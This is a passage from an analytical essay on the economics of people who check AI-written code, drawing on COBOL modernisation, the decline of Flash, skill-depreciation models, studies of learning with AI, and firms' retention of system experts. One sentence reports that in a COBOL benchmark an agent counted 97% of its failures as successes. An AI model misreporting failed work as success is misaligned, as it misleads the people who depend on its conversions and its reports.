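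According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*, IBM replied that moving code can't reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM has an obvious interest in this argument, but mainframe engineers made a similar one. One engineer quoted in IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026) called the code "the starting point, not the destination", because a new system also has to grow with demand, recover from failures and encrypt its data. The consultancy Thoughtworks was more enthusiastic in *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*, but it sells AI-assisted modernisation itself.

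AI models have become much better at the coding part. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 18.1% on COBOL in *Legacy-Bench*, a test by Factory, which sells coding agents. Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that by October 2026, OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's COBOL migration tests. The two tests differ, so the scores can't be compared directly. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a broader test in which models rebuild working programs in another language, the best score that month was 69.83%.

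A company that converts its payroll or accounts also needs to find the failures. In Factory's test, the agent counted 97% of its failures as successes. Smith says the real test is whether the conversion preserves business logic, exact arithmetic and the way the system behaves in use. COBOL, for example, normally cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer asks it to round. If a bank pays interest on 10 million accounts each month, rounding to the nearest cent instead of cutting off costs it half a cent more per account on average, or about $50,000 a month. Comparing the old and new outputs would reveal the difference, but someone would still have to find out whether customers' contracts require the old behaviour or whether it was an unnoticed mistake.

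There is little evidence yet on hiring after the announcement, since no public series reliably counts COBOL jobs. Employers and vendors seem to expect to need mainframe skills for some time. In September 2026, IBM released COBOL Elevate, a product for gradual modernisation. Nordqvist sees the release as part of a wider move away from replacing whole systems at once. Information Age's *Anyone know how to repair a mainframe?* (2026) describes employers that develop their own technical talent.

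AI may also make it easier to train replacements. In *Bob for IBM Z* (2026), a RedMonk interview sponsored by IBM, Rich Larin describes a data dictionary that records what experts know about a system. Larin runs IBM's work on tools for mainframe developers, and IBM claims the dictionary shortens a new developer's onboarding from years to months. If that is roughly true, a COBOL veteran's knowledge will become less scarce even at companies that never convert their code.

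Conversion could therefore affect pay as the year-2000 repairs did, raising it while experts are needed to check the result and lowering it once they have finished. A bank with ten maintainers, for example, might need 15 people who understand the old system during a two-year conversion, and three afterwards. An expert close to retirement might benefit greatly, but a 25-year-old who learned COBOL for this work would be taking a considerable risk.

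### What happened to Flash developers

*The death of a technical skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) studies the decline of Flash. On 29 April 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published a letter explaining why iPhones and iPads wouldn't support Flash. Google's Android later dropped it too. Learning Flash properly took months or years, so developers stood to lose a substantial investment.

The data came from a large online market where employers post short projects and freelancers apply. They include applications, hourly pay, hours worked and the skills employers listed for each project. The detailed results here come from a long draft of the paper, Horton and Tambe (2020). The table shows what happened to Flash work after Apple's letter and, for several measures, compares it with PHP, a widely used language for websites.

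| Measure | Change after April 2010 |
|---|---|
| Flash jobs posted | Fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015 |
| Applications per job | Stayed close to those for PHP jobs |
| Share of jobs filled | Did not rise, and may have fallen relative to PHP |
| Average hourly pay | Did not fall relative to PHP |
| Hours per active Flash worker | Rose from about 40 to nearly 60 a month |

Flash developers left about as fast as the jobs disappeared, and fewer new people came in. Departures peaked about five months after the letter, when there were still plenty of Flash jobs. The few developers who remained therefore had more Flash work each, even though total hours fell sharply. If all the developers had stayed, many more of them would have competed for each job, and pay should have fallen.

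Horton and Tambe tested whether average pay had held up only because the weakest developers left. They followed 1,397 people who had worked with Flash before the letter and compared them with 1,342 freelancers who hadn't. The two groups had similar pay, experience and hours beforehand. Afterwards, the Flash group's average hourly pay across all their work didn't fall relative to the other group's. They were also no more likely to leave the platform, so the departure of weaker developers doesn't explain the result.

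Hours fell by about 10% for developers with any Flash experience and by an estimated 20% for those who had done only Flash work, although these estimates are imprecise. The most specialised developers also sent about 10% more applications. Hours rose for Flash developers who knew HTML5, the technology that largely replaced Flash. Those who knew general programming languages such as Java or C++ earned more per hour than those who didn't.

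In a survey of 186 former Flash developers, about half reported a significant fall in their Flash hours, and about 30% a significant fall in their Flash pay. Some others said that rates had risen because so few Flash developers were left. So the flat average hid both gains and losses. However, the developers' memories of a change seven years earlier may be less accurate than the platform's records.

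### Why a declining skill may have to pay more

Developers choose projects for what they will learn as well as for the pay. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* describes the future value of that learning as a form of pay outside the wage. In the survey, developers said they bid about 40% below their usual rate on average when starting with a new technology. At that discount, someone who normally charges $50 an hour would accept $30, expecting the experience to raise their later earnings.

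Suppose a Flash project and an HTML5 project both pay $40 an hour, and a young developer expects the experience from either to be worth another $10 an hour in future. After Apple's letter, the Flash experience is worth nothing to them, so they will take a Flash project only if it pays at least $50. A developer who plans to retire next year gets no future benefit from either project and will still work on Flash for $40.

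The people who remain in a declining skill tend to be older. In the bidding data, younger and middle-aged developers began to ask for more pay on Flash projects than on others, while the oldest third bid about the same on both. Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old technology should consider hiring older workers, who are less worried about a skill's future.

Pay and hours clearly fell only for the oldest third of Flash developers, measured by years since leaving school. The youngest third may have earned slightly more. Older developers had typically built up more Flash knowledge and had less time left to benefit from learning something else.

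Horton and Tambe's model shows when a premium appears. Each person works for two periods. In the first they are still learning and have productivity y, which is less than 1, and in the second they have productivity 1. Anyone who switches skills has to start again at y. People value the second period's earnings at a fraction β of the first's. Suppose everyone knows that the old skill will be useless after this period. A newcomer will choose it only if

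pay in the old skill ÷ pay in the new skill = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

or more. If beginners are 80% as productive as experienced people and β is 0.9, the old skill has to pay 22.5% more. To check this, let the new skill pay $100 for a full unit of work. Someone who starts there earns $80 now and $100 later, worth $170 in total. Someone who starts in the old skill at $122.50 earns $98 now and then $80 as a beginner in the new skill, which is also worth $170.

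But employers pay this premium only while they still need newcomers to the old skill. With these numbers, and with each person working more when pay rises, they need newcomers if demand falls by less than about 32%. If demand falls by more than about 56%, some experienced people have to leave, and pay drops to what they could earn as beginners elsewhere, which is 20% less than before. If demand falls by an amount between those two figures, employers need all the experienced people but no newcomers, so pay should end up between the premium and that lower level.

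The size of the premium also depends on how hard the skill is to learn. If beginners are half as productive as experienced people, the premium is 90%. If AI tools make beginners 95% as productive from the start, the premium is less than 5%. Faster training on mainframes could therefore keep COBOL pay down even if most veterans retire.

The model is deliberately simple, and Flash workers could adjust relatively easily. Freelancers could move to a new technology by taking a small project in it and learning from the work. Bank employees may have to change employer to do the same, and their knowledge of their current bank's systems would then lose its value. Flash jobs also declined over several years, by about 28% a year on average, which gave people time to leave. A sudden collapse could have left many specialists unemployed and made pay fall much further.

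The mechanism still helps explain COBOL. Employers may not have to pay a large premium because they can keep older programmers who don't need one to stay, train a few recruits and send some of the work abroad. Meanwhile, young programmers can reasonably avoid COBOL even if it pays slightly better. Horton and Tambe think employers can't escape a shortage of developers by using older technology, since people avoid skills with no future unless the pay makes up for it. That reluctance can look like a severe shortage to an employer that refuses to raise its offer.

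### How obsolescence flattens earnings

Most skills lose value more gradually than Flash did. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measures this by comparing the skills that US employers asked for in 2007 and 2019. By 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one skill that was absent or very rare in 2007, compared with fewer than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements in computing and mathematics listed a skill that later became obsolete, such as Flash.

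Experience normally raises pay because people get better at their work. But if the work keeps changing, some of what they have learned stops being useful. In Deming and Noray's model, a person's pay in year t is

w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the going rate in the career, H is what they learned at school, a is what they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The first bracket grows with experience, and the second shrinks as old knowledge loses its value.

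Suppose one career starts at $60,000 and replaces 1% of its tasks a year, while another starts at $84,000 and replaces 2%. If H is 1 and a is 0.05 in both, the first pays about $98,000 after twenty years and the second about $112,000. The faster-changing career still pays more, but its lead has fallen from 40% to 14%.

The actual decline is smaller. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. A difference in Δ of about a third of a percentage point a year is enough to produce this decline in the formula. The decline seems to come more from the jobs than from the degrees. Graduates of other subjects who worked in computing or engineering started with a premium of about 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade, while the relative earnings of computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other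 fields grew.

Experienced technical workers also have to keep learning. About 41% of advertisements for technology-intensive jobs listed new skills, both for beginners and for people with at least 12 years of experience. Deming and Noray also found that people with higher test scores were more likely to work in science and technology at age 24, but no more likely by 40. They interpret this as fast learners moving to careers where skills stay valuable for longer.

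Companies that need experienced people to judge code could have a problem if the knowledge those people rely on goes out of date every few years, because some of the most able will leave just as their judgement becomes most useful. COBOL maintainers, by contrast, can use the same knowledge of the language for decades. Their main risk is that much of this knowledge suddenly loses its value when their employer replaces the whole system.

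### What carries over to people who check AI-written code

The biggest difference from COBOL is that the amount of AI-written code is still growing fast, while demand for COBOL maintenance depends on old systems and few organisations start new ones. Checkers could therefore be in the position COBOL programmers were in before 2000, but with no set date when the work ends.

A company needs far more recruits when its workload is growing than when it is stable. A company with 100 COBOL maintainers and a stable workload has to recruit five people a year if five retire. A company with 100 checkers that also loses five a year, but whose workload grows by 30% a year, has to recruit 35 or pay its current staff to do more. If better automated checks also reduce the share of changes that people examine by a quarter each year, the workload shrinks slightly (1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98), and the company needs only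 two or three recruits. We can't tell from COBOL which of these will happen, because COBOL maintenance never had a similar combination of rapidly growing code and improving automated checks.

The Flash evidence applies more directly because it shows that people respond to a skill's expected future. Students who believe machines will soon do most checking have the same reason to avoid learning it as a young developer had to avoid Flash in 2011. Companies might then have to pay checkers more even if demand for them isn't growing. If students instead expect checkers to be needed for decades, more will learn the skill, which will hold pay down. So high pay for checkers could be a sign that people expect the work to disappear.

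Employers can also have their existing developers review more code, as many already do. This should limit the pay premium for ordinary checking, much as the easy move to HTML5 kept Flash developers' pay from falling. It will help less with systems that few developers have the experience to judge.

The COBOL example suggests that knowing why a program's rules exist will stay scarce longer than knowing the language it's written in. AI tools can explain an unfamiliar language, and IBM's and Anthropic's tools already help newcomers navigate old code. But suppose a pension program calculates benefits differently for everyone hired before 1983. An agent can find the rule, translate it correctly and test that the new program gives the same answers. But if nobody wrote down why the rule exists, the agent can't tell from the code whether the law still requires it, whether the company promised it to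 a union, or whether someone made a mistake 40 years ago. A young programmer who has never learned COBOL but knows the pension scheme may be better at judging the new program than a COBOL expert who doesn't know the scheme.

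## How people learn to check code, and what happens when juniors are not hired

Most verifiers do the work for decades once trained, so companies that stop hiring juniors may not run short of experienced verifiers for a long time. When they do run short, they will need years to train replacements.

### How fast the pool can shrink

Let S be the number of verifiers this year, d the share who leave each year, and E the number of newly trained people who join. Next year's number is

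(1 − d)S + E

Verifiers leave by retiring, by changing career, or by going so long without practice that nobody should rely on their judgement. If there are 1,000 verifiers and 4% leave each year, 40 new people a year keep the number constant. Now suppose only 20 join each year. After t years the pool is

500 + 500 × 0.96ᵗ

which is 832 people after ten years and approaches 500 in the long run. If heavier workloads also push the share who leave up to 5%, only 759 are left after ten years.

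Suppose companies see the problem in year ten and go back to hiring 40 trainees a year, but training takes seven years. Until the first of these trainees qualify, only 20 people a year join, and the pool falls further, to 750. It then takes almost ten years to get back to 832, and never quite reaches 1,000 again. If companies hire 60 trainees a year instead, the pool returns to 1,000 about 17 years after they change course. With 80 a year, it takes between 12 and 13 years.

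The same delay initially hides the effect of hiring fewer beginners. People hired earlier keep qualifying for another seven years, so the number of verifiers doesn't change at first. Companies that cut junior hiring in 2023 would start to notice in about 2030.

These figures imply a shortage only if companies still need about 1,000 verifiers. The 832 people would be more than enough if better automated checks reduced the need by a fifth, to about 800, over the ten years.

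### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for the possibility that automating junior work removes the practice that produces senior people. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier formulas, their equation for the rate of change of human experience is

δ × Tᵞ × (W + fP)^(1 − γ) − dS

Here S is the stock of experience, T is time spent in education, W is time on routine work, and P is time on simulated practice. The fidelity f runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the simulation replaces real work. The weight γ is larger for skills that depend more on theory, δ sets the overall speed of learning, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

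The equation multiplies education and practice, so someone with no practice gains no experience, however long they study. If γ is 0.3, the skill depends mostly on practice. A junior who loses half of their routine work to agents would then gain experience 38% more slowly. Doubling the time in education would reduce the loss to 24%, and eliminating it would take five times as much education. If γ is 0.7, the loss without extra education is only 19%. Nobody has measured γ for code review, so the equation is more useful for seeing what the argument depends on than for forecasting.

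Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors who work alongside experts learn which details matter. Suppose a junior at the online shop spends two days finding out why refunds fail on orders paid partly with a voucher. They learn how the payment system works, and may later notice when an agent's change would break it. If an agent finds and fixes the fault in five minutes, the shop saves two days of work, but the junior learns very little.

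There is some evidence that this is happening. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed eight students and recent graduates and six experienced engineers in South Korea in March 2026. They conclude that seniors now give AI much of the work that used to go to juniors, and that students feel pressure to use AI because everyone around them does. They also found that seniors and juniors see the situation differently, which makes the problem harder for either group to correct. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited from their own networks, or how much juniors fail to learn on the job, because none of the juniors had started work yet.

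The evidence that young engineers learn from experienced colleagues is firmer. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes research by Emanuel and colleagues on office closures and returns to the office at a large US firm. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

The argument's weakest assumption is that routine coding is the practice reviewers need. Some routine work, such as building the tenth nearly identical web form, teaches very little. Reviewing is also practice, and the firms that Chen and Stratton studied did much more of it after adopting agents. The loss depends on whether juniors do some of that reviewing, and whether people can learn to judge code without first writing a lot of it.

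### When training juniors still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model when a firm still gains from training a junior. Juniors can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so in exchange they do work worth more than their wages. A law firm, for example, can bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, according to Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem* in Silicon Continent. In the model, the firm controls how fast the junior learns and has a reason to prolong the training.

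AI changes this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost free, so juniors are worth nothing to the firm until they know enough to outperform AI. But it can make fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and makes advanced juniors more valuable. According to Garicano and Rayo, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

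A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces Y a year and the interest rate is r. A junior can leave at any time and earn what they are able to produce, so the firm has to teach slowly enough that staying until the end is worth more than leaving. This means that the junior's output can grow by at most r a year. If training lasts T years, the junior has to start at an output of Ye^(−rT), and the firm's total profit, valued at the start, is

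T × Y × e^(−rT)

The profit is highest when T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The junior then starts at Y/e. As long as AI alone produces less than that, the firm can train people exactly as before. If AI produces more, the junior has to start closer to fully trained, and the firm has less knowledge left to teach in exchange for cheap work. In the table, a fully trained person is assumed to produce the same amount with or without AI.

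| Output of a trained person ÷ output of AI alone | Length of training | Firm's profit from training, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 73% |
| 1.1 | 1 year | 24% |

Profit falls slowly at first and then very quickly. Firms also pay to recruit juniors and settle them in, so they may stop training people well before the point shown in the last row. But training can still be profitable when the ratio is below e. If AI raises a trained person's output by half and the ratio is 1.5, the firm earns about 10% more from training than it did before AI.

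To find the ratio for code review, a company would have to compare what its best people produce with AI to what AI produces alone, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. The ratio is probably lowest for ordinary changes, where AI needs little help, and higher for payment systems and old code that few people understand. If so, firms could keep training specialists but stop training general developers, even though many specialists started as general developers.

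Ide shows that the number of junior jobs can stay the same while juniors learn less. In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert needs several novices, so only the best experts take any on. As in Garicano and Rayo's model, novices can offer only their work in return for training, because their wages can't fall below zero.

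Suppose each expert needs five novices. With equal numbers of experts and novices, the best 20% of experts train the whole next generation. If machines take over enough work that each expert needs only two novices, every novice still has a job, but they are spread across the best 50% of experts. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing. But the average novice has a worse teacher, and will later be a worse teacher too.

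The effect on growth depends on how far the best experts are ahead of the others. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, skill grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

n^(1/α)

where n is the number of novices per expert and α is lower when the best are further ahead. With α at 3, skill grows by 71% a generation if each expert trains five novices, and by 59% if each trains four.

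AI could also have the opposite effect. If agents let a top engineer run two projects with four juniors on each, eight juniors learn from that engineer instead of five, and skill grows faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but also notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. The model's assumption that novices copy their teacher's skill perfectly is too strong, though Ide relaxes it in extensions. For software, this means employment figures by age can miss part of the damage, because a graduate who joins a small firm with no experienced reviewers counts the same as one who joins a team full of them.

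*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where people learn faster when more tasks are left for them to do, and skilled managers use AI to create new tasks. If learning on the job is powerful enough, the same technology can lead the economy to settle into a state with many skilled managers, who keep creating work for beginners to learn from, or into one with few. As AI gets cheaper, the first state improves, while the second gets worse until firms automate all entry-level work and nobody learns. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because their profits are about the same in both states and most of the loss falls on workers.

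### Whether people learn less with AI help

All these models assume that people learn by doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half were randomly given access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does, and finding errors.

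Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The typical person who coded by hand scored better than about three quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. People who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, perhaps because both groups had read a similar amount of it.

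Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
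| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more curious developers. The groups are also tiny. The table suggests ways to learn with AI, but it can't show that telling everyone to ask for explanations would close the gap.

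Shen and Tamkin's result is good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a task. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and they checked screen recordings after about a third of participants assigned to work without AI in an early pilot used it anyway. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. But the study tested knowledge of one library immediately after less than an hour's work, and nobody had to review a real change. It also used a 2024 chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people using them don't have to work out what to ask.

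Later trials have had mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for 26 students who worked without it. But only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of the others. People understandably forget lines they didn't write, and a reviewer can look those up, but forgetting how the program works would be more serious.

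*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of AI help in a series of logic puzzles. People with no AI improved their scores by 1.95 points, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this pattern if help replaces practice, but the evidence for the pattern is statistically weak.

By contrast, AI improved learning in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Students who studied with AI scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Excluding students who broke the test rules reduced the estimate to as little as 0.15, depending on how the researchers identified the rule-breakers. Part of the gain remained a week later.

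*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this trial with work by Liu and colleagues, whose trials had 1,222 participants. In those trials, people who had used AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The two results are partly compatible, because Contractor and Reyes found the gains mostly among students who asked AI to explain concepts, while Liu and colleagues found the harm mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people in both studies chose how to use AI, so these patterns don't establish that the type of use caused the difference.

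Using AI may have close to zero average effect on how well students learn to program. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it. When they couldn't, those who had learned with AI scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error from −0.36 to 0.24. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, and most lasted less than ten weeks. They give little support to the idea that any use of AI ruins learning, but they also show that good work done with AI is poor evidence that a student could check that work alone.

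### Whether experienced developers lose skill

There is much less evidence on people who already know how to judge code. Maier and colleagues list the loss of skill among experienced developers as a subject for future research. *Agents That Teach* (2026) warns that skills deteriorate when people stop using them, but the controlled study it cites, by Shen and Tamkin, tested whether people learned something new rather than whether they lost skills they already had.

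Anthropic describes the participants in that trial as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and those who used AI scored lower at every level of experience. Computing skills go out of date quickly, so senior engineers who learn less from each new tool will gradually become worse judges of current code, even if they forget nothing.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's use of AI three times and found signs that they were becoming less confident in their ability to verify its answers. The survey wasn't specific to developers, and confidence is a poor measure of skill. People may also lose confidence because they have seen AI make convincing mistakes, and that experience should make them better at checking.

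The clearest warning comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths. After the doctors started using AI in some examinations, the share of their unaided examinations that found a growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. Software reviewers also differ from these doctors because many now do more reviewing than before, so they may stay in practice at judging code while losing fluency in writing it.

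*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how people practise that is consistent with AI use, and traced it to newer groups of users rather than established users adopting AI. The evidence is descriptive, so it doesn't show that AI caused the shift. If the paper is right, the number of capable verifiers will fall mainly because fewer people learn to verify code well, and the decline will take years to show.

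### Fewer students, then perhaps too few graduates

The supply of future verifiers also depends on how many people study computing, and in the United States that number is falling fast. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell in fall 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The National Student Clearinghouse also reported declines in computing the year before, of between 3.6% and 14.0% depending on the type of institution and level of study.

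These figures count students in every year of study, so they can understate the drop in new students. If a four-year programme has four equal year groups and only the newest shrinks, a 12.4% fall in the total means the new group is about half its usual size. The true drop is probably smaller, because older students also leave or change subject. The figures are preliminary, and they leave out the many developers who never took a computing degree.

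A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 and then needs seven years of experience will be ready to judge difficult code changes in 2037. If students choose degrees based on today's job market, there can be too many graduates in some years and too few in others, a pattern economists call a cobweb.

Suppose starting pay rises by 1% for every 1% by which companies' demand exceeds the number of graduates, and a 1% change in pay changes the number of graduates by 0.8% four years later. The table shows what happens if demand falls by 20% in one year and is back to normal by year four. All figures are relative to normal.

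| Year | Demand for graduates | Number of graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | 0% | −20% |
| 4 | 0% | −16% | +16% |
| 8 | 0% | +13% | −13% |
| 12 | 0% | −10% | +10% |

One bad year causes a shortage, then a glut, then another shortage. The swings gradually shrink, but they would grow if the number of graduates changed by more than 1% for each 1% change in pay.

In 1976, Richard Freeman found a similar pattern among US engineers. High starting salaries drew in students who then graduated into a crowded market, which discouraged the next group. But Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that engineering students look further ahead and respond to their career prospects. If students foresee a shortage, some will enrol early and reduce it. Shortages are harder to foresee when demand depends on how good AI becomes at checking code, which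 even experts disagree about.

Colleges respond slowly too. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how colleges expanded to meet the boom and now face a bust. If they close programmes, they may not have enough teachers when demand recovers.

Companies' own hiring can swing in a similar way. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, modelled what happens when AI makes workers more productive. In the model, firms freeze junior hiring for a while, which leaves them with many mid-level staff and few juniors. The ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level, but it may swing back and forth first.

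If AI also makes people learn faster, there will be fewer juniors per senior in the long run. A pool of 1,000 verifiers that needs 40 new people a year has 280 trainees if training takes seven years, but only 160 if it takes four. Junior employment could then fall by 43% without reducing the supply of verifiers. A fall in junior employment is therefore worrying only if training takes about as long as before.

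### Learning faster, and learning by supervising agents

Shorter training would also help companies recover from a shortage. In the earlier example, if training took four years instead of seven, the pool would fall to 782 instead of 750 after companies changed course. With 60 trainees a year, it would return to 1,000 after about 13 years instead of 17.

AI tutors are one way to shorten training. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built AI tutor gained about 0.56 standard deviations more than learners who used an ordinary AI assistant. The tutor's advantage over an AI set up to act as a teacher was too small to distinguish from chance. The design of the tool seems to matter, but learners were tested immediately after learning, and a good score on such a test doesn't show that someone is ready to approve changes to a payment system. *Agents That Teach* proposes that coding agents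 should teach developers as they work, which would avoid the need for separate lessons, though developers in a hurry may ignore the teaching.

Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful about simulated practice. Companies already have good material for it in their records of changes that later caused failures. A trainee could review such a change without knowing what happened, write down any concerns, and then compare them with the real fault. They would learn within minutes what they had missed, whereas a reviewer in ordinary work may wait months to find out and often never does. A trainee can also see 20 serious faults in a week this way, instead of one or two a year.

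The number of hours of simulated practice a junior needs depends on how realistic the simulation is. Suppose agents reduce a junior's routine work from 30 hours a week to 10. If an hour of simulation is worth half an hour of real work, replacing the lost practice takes 40 hours a week, which leaves the junior no time for anything else. If it is worth 90% of an hour, replacing the lost practice takes about 22. These hours produce nothing the company can sell, so someone has to pay for them. Catalini and colleagues call this a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice".

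Juniors could also learn by supervising agents on real work. A junior who used to write one change a day might now direct agents through five and see many more designs and mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who let AI write the code and then asked it questions had the highest scores, though two people are too few to prove much. Supervising probably teaches best when the junior has to predict what the code will do or explain it to a senior colleague before merging it. A junior who only checks that the tests pass is working the way the low-scoring groups did.

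This kind of training takes senior people's time, which is already scarce. Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, senior engineers at Microsoft, argue that agents make experienced engineers faster but slow down beginners, who can't yet steer the agents or check their work. According to McKinsey, they want companies to keep hiring beginners anyway, accept that this reduces output at first, and make the beginners' growth an explicit goal.

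Some companies say they are hiring juniors. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, announced in 2025 that it aimed to hire 1,111 interns in 2026, and IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. These are plans, and an internship of a few months is a small part of seven years' training. A few large announcements also don't show that junior hiring has started to rise across the industry, since companies that hire fewer juniors have no reason to announce it.

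## Why firms keep or lose the people who understand their systems

Training new verifiers takes years, so for now companies depend on the ones they have. Many of these people are valuable mainly because they know one particular system. At the online shop, for example, someone may remember that a refund rule exists because of a lawsuit. Such firm-specific knowledge is worth little to other employers, but it matters a great deal for checking code because most reviewers rely on their existing knowledge of the code.

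### The retention calculation

Suppose an expert costs c a year, p is the yearly chance of a serious failure that the expert would prevent, and L is the loss that the company itself would bear. The company gains by keeping the expert if

p × L > c

If c is $250,000 and p is 2%, the break-even loss is $12.5 million. If the company bears only a quarter of the harm and its customers or the public bear the rest, the total harm must exceed $50 million before keeping the expert is worth the cost.

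Nobody can accurately measure p, the yearly chance of failure, for a single system, since a failure with a 2% yearly chance happens about once in 50 years. A manager who guesses 1% instead of 2% will put the break-even loss at $25 million instead of $12.5 million. If the worst plausible loss is $15 million, the manager will let the expert go because of that guess.

Most companies never do this calculation, because their experts also do ordinary work. If an expert's everyday coding and reviewing would cost $200,000 to replace, protection against rare failures costs the remaining $50,000, and the break-even loss is $2.5 million. If coding agents cut the cost of replacing the everyday work to $50,000, the protection costs $200,000 and the break-even loss rises to $10 million, even if the expert is just as good at preventing failures as before.

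A second expert on the same system is much harder to justify. Suppose one expert prevents these failures as well as two would, so the second matters only if the first leaves. If the first has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and takes a year to replace, the second expert's p is 10% × 2% = 0.2%. The break-even loss is then $125 million, which could explain why a company might let a single person become the only one who understands an old system. A cheaper solution is to have a colleague spend a tenth of their time on the system, perhaps by reviewing changes to it. This costs $25,000 a year, and if the colleague could take over when needed, the break-even loss falls back to $12.5 million.

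The person deciding may also leave before anything goes wrong. Dismissing the expert saves $250,000 a year, but with p at 2% and a failure that would cost the company $20 million, it adds $400,000 a year in expected losses. Even so, a manager who makes this bad decision has a 94% chance of getting through the next three years without the failure (0.98³ ≈ 0.94) and with the savings to show for it.

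### Bargaining, poaching and training

An expert with firm-specific knowledge and their employer each have something to lose if the expert leaves. Suppose the expert could earn $180,000 elsewhere, and the company would be $400,000 a year worse off without them, before counting their salary. Both are better off if the expert stays at any salary between those figures, and splitting the gain evenly gives a salary of $290,000. Actual pay could be much lower, because the expert has no rival offer that high and the company may not realise what it would lose. This may be one reason COBOL programmers earn less than their reputation suggests.

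Experts can weaken their bargaining position by writing down what they know. If good documentation reduces what the company would lose if the expert left to $250,000, an even split gives the expert only $215,000, which is $75,000 a year less than before. Catalini and colleagues nevertheless expect experts to record their knowledge, and so help train the AI that replaces them, because it pays each of them to do so. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". Whether it pays depends on what the employer offers in return. Someone who plans to retire next year has little future pay to lose, so they may be the cheapest expert to ask.

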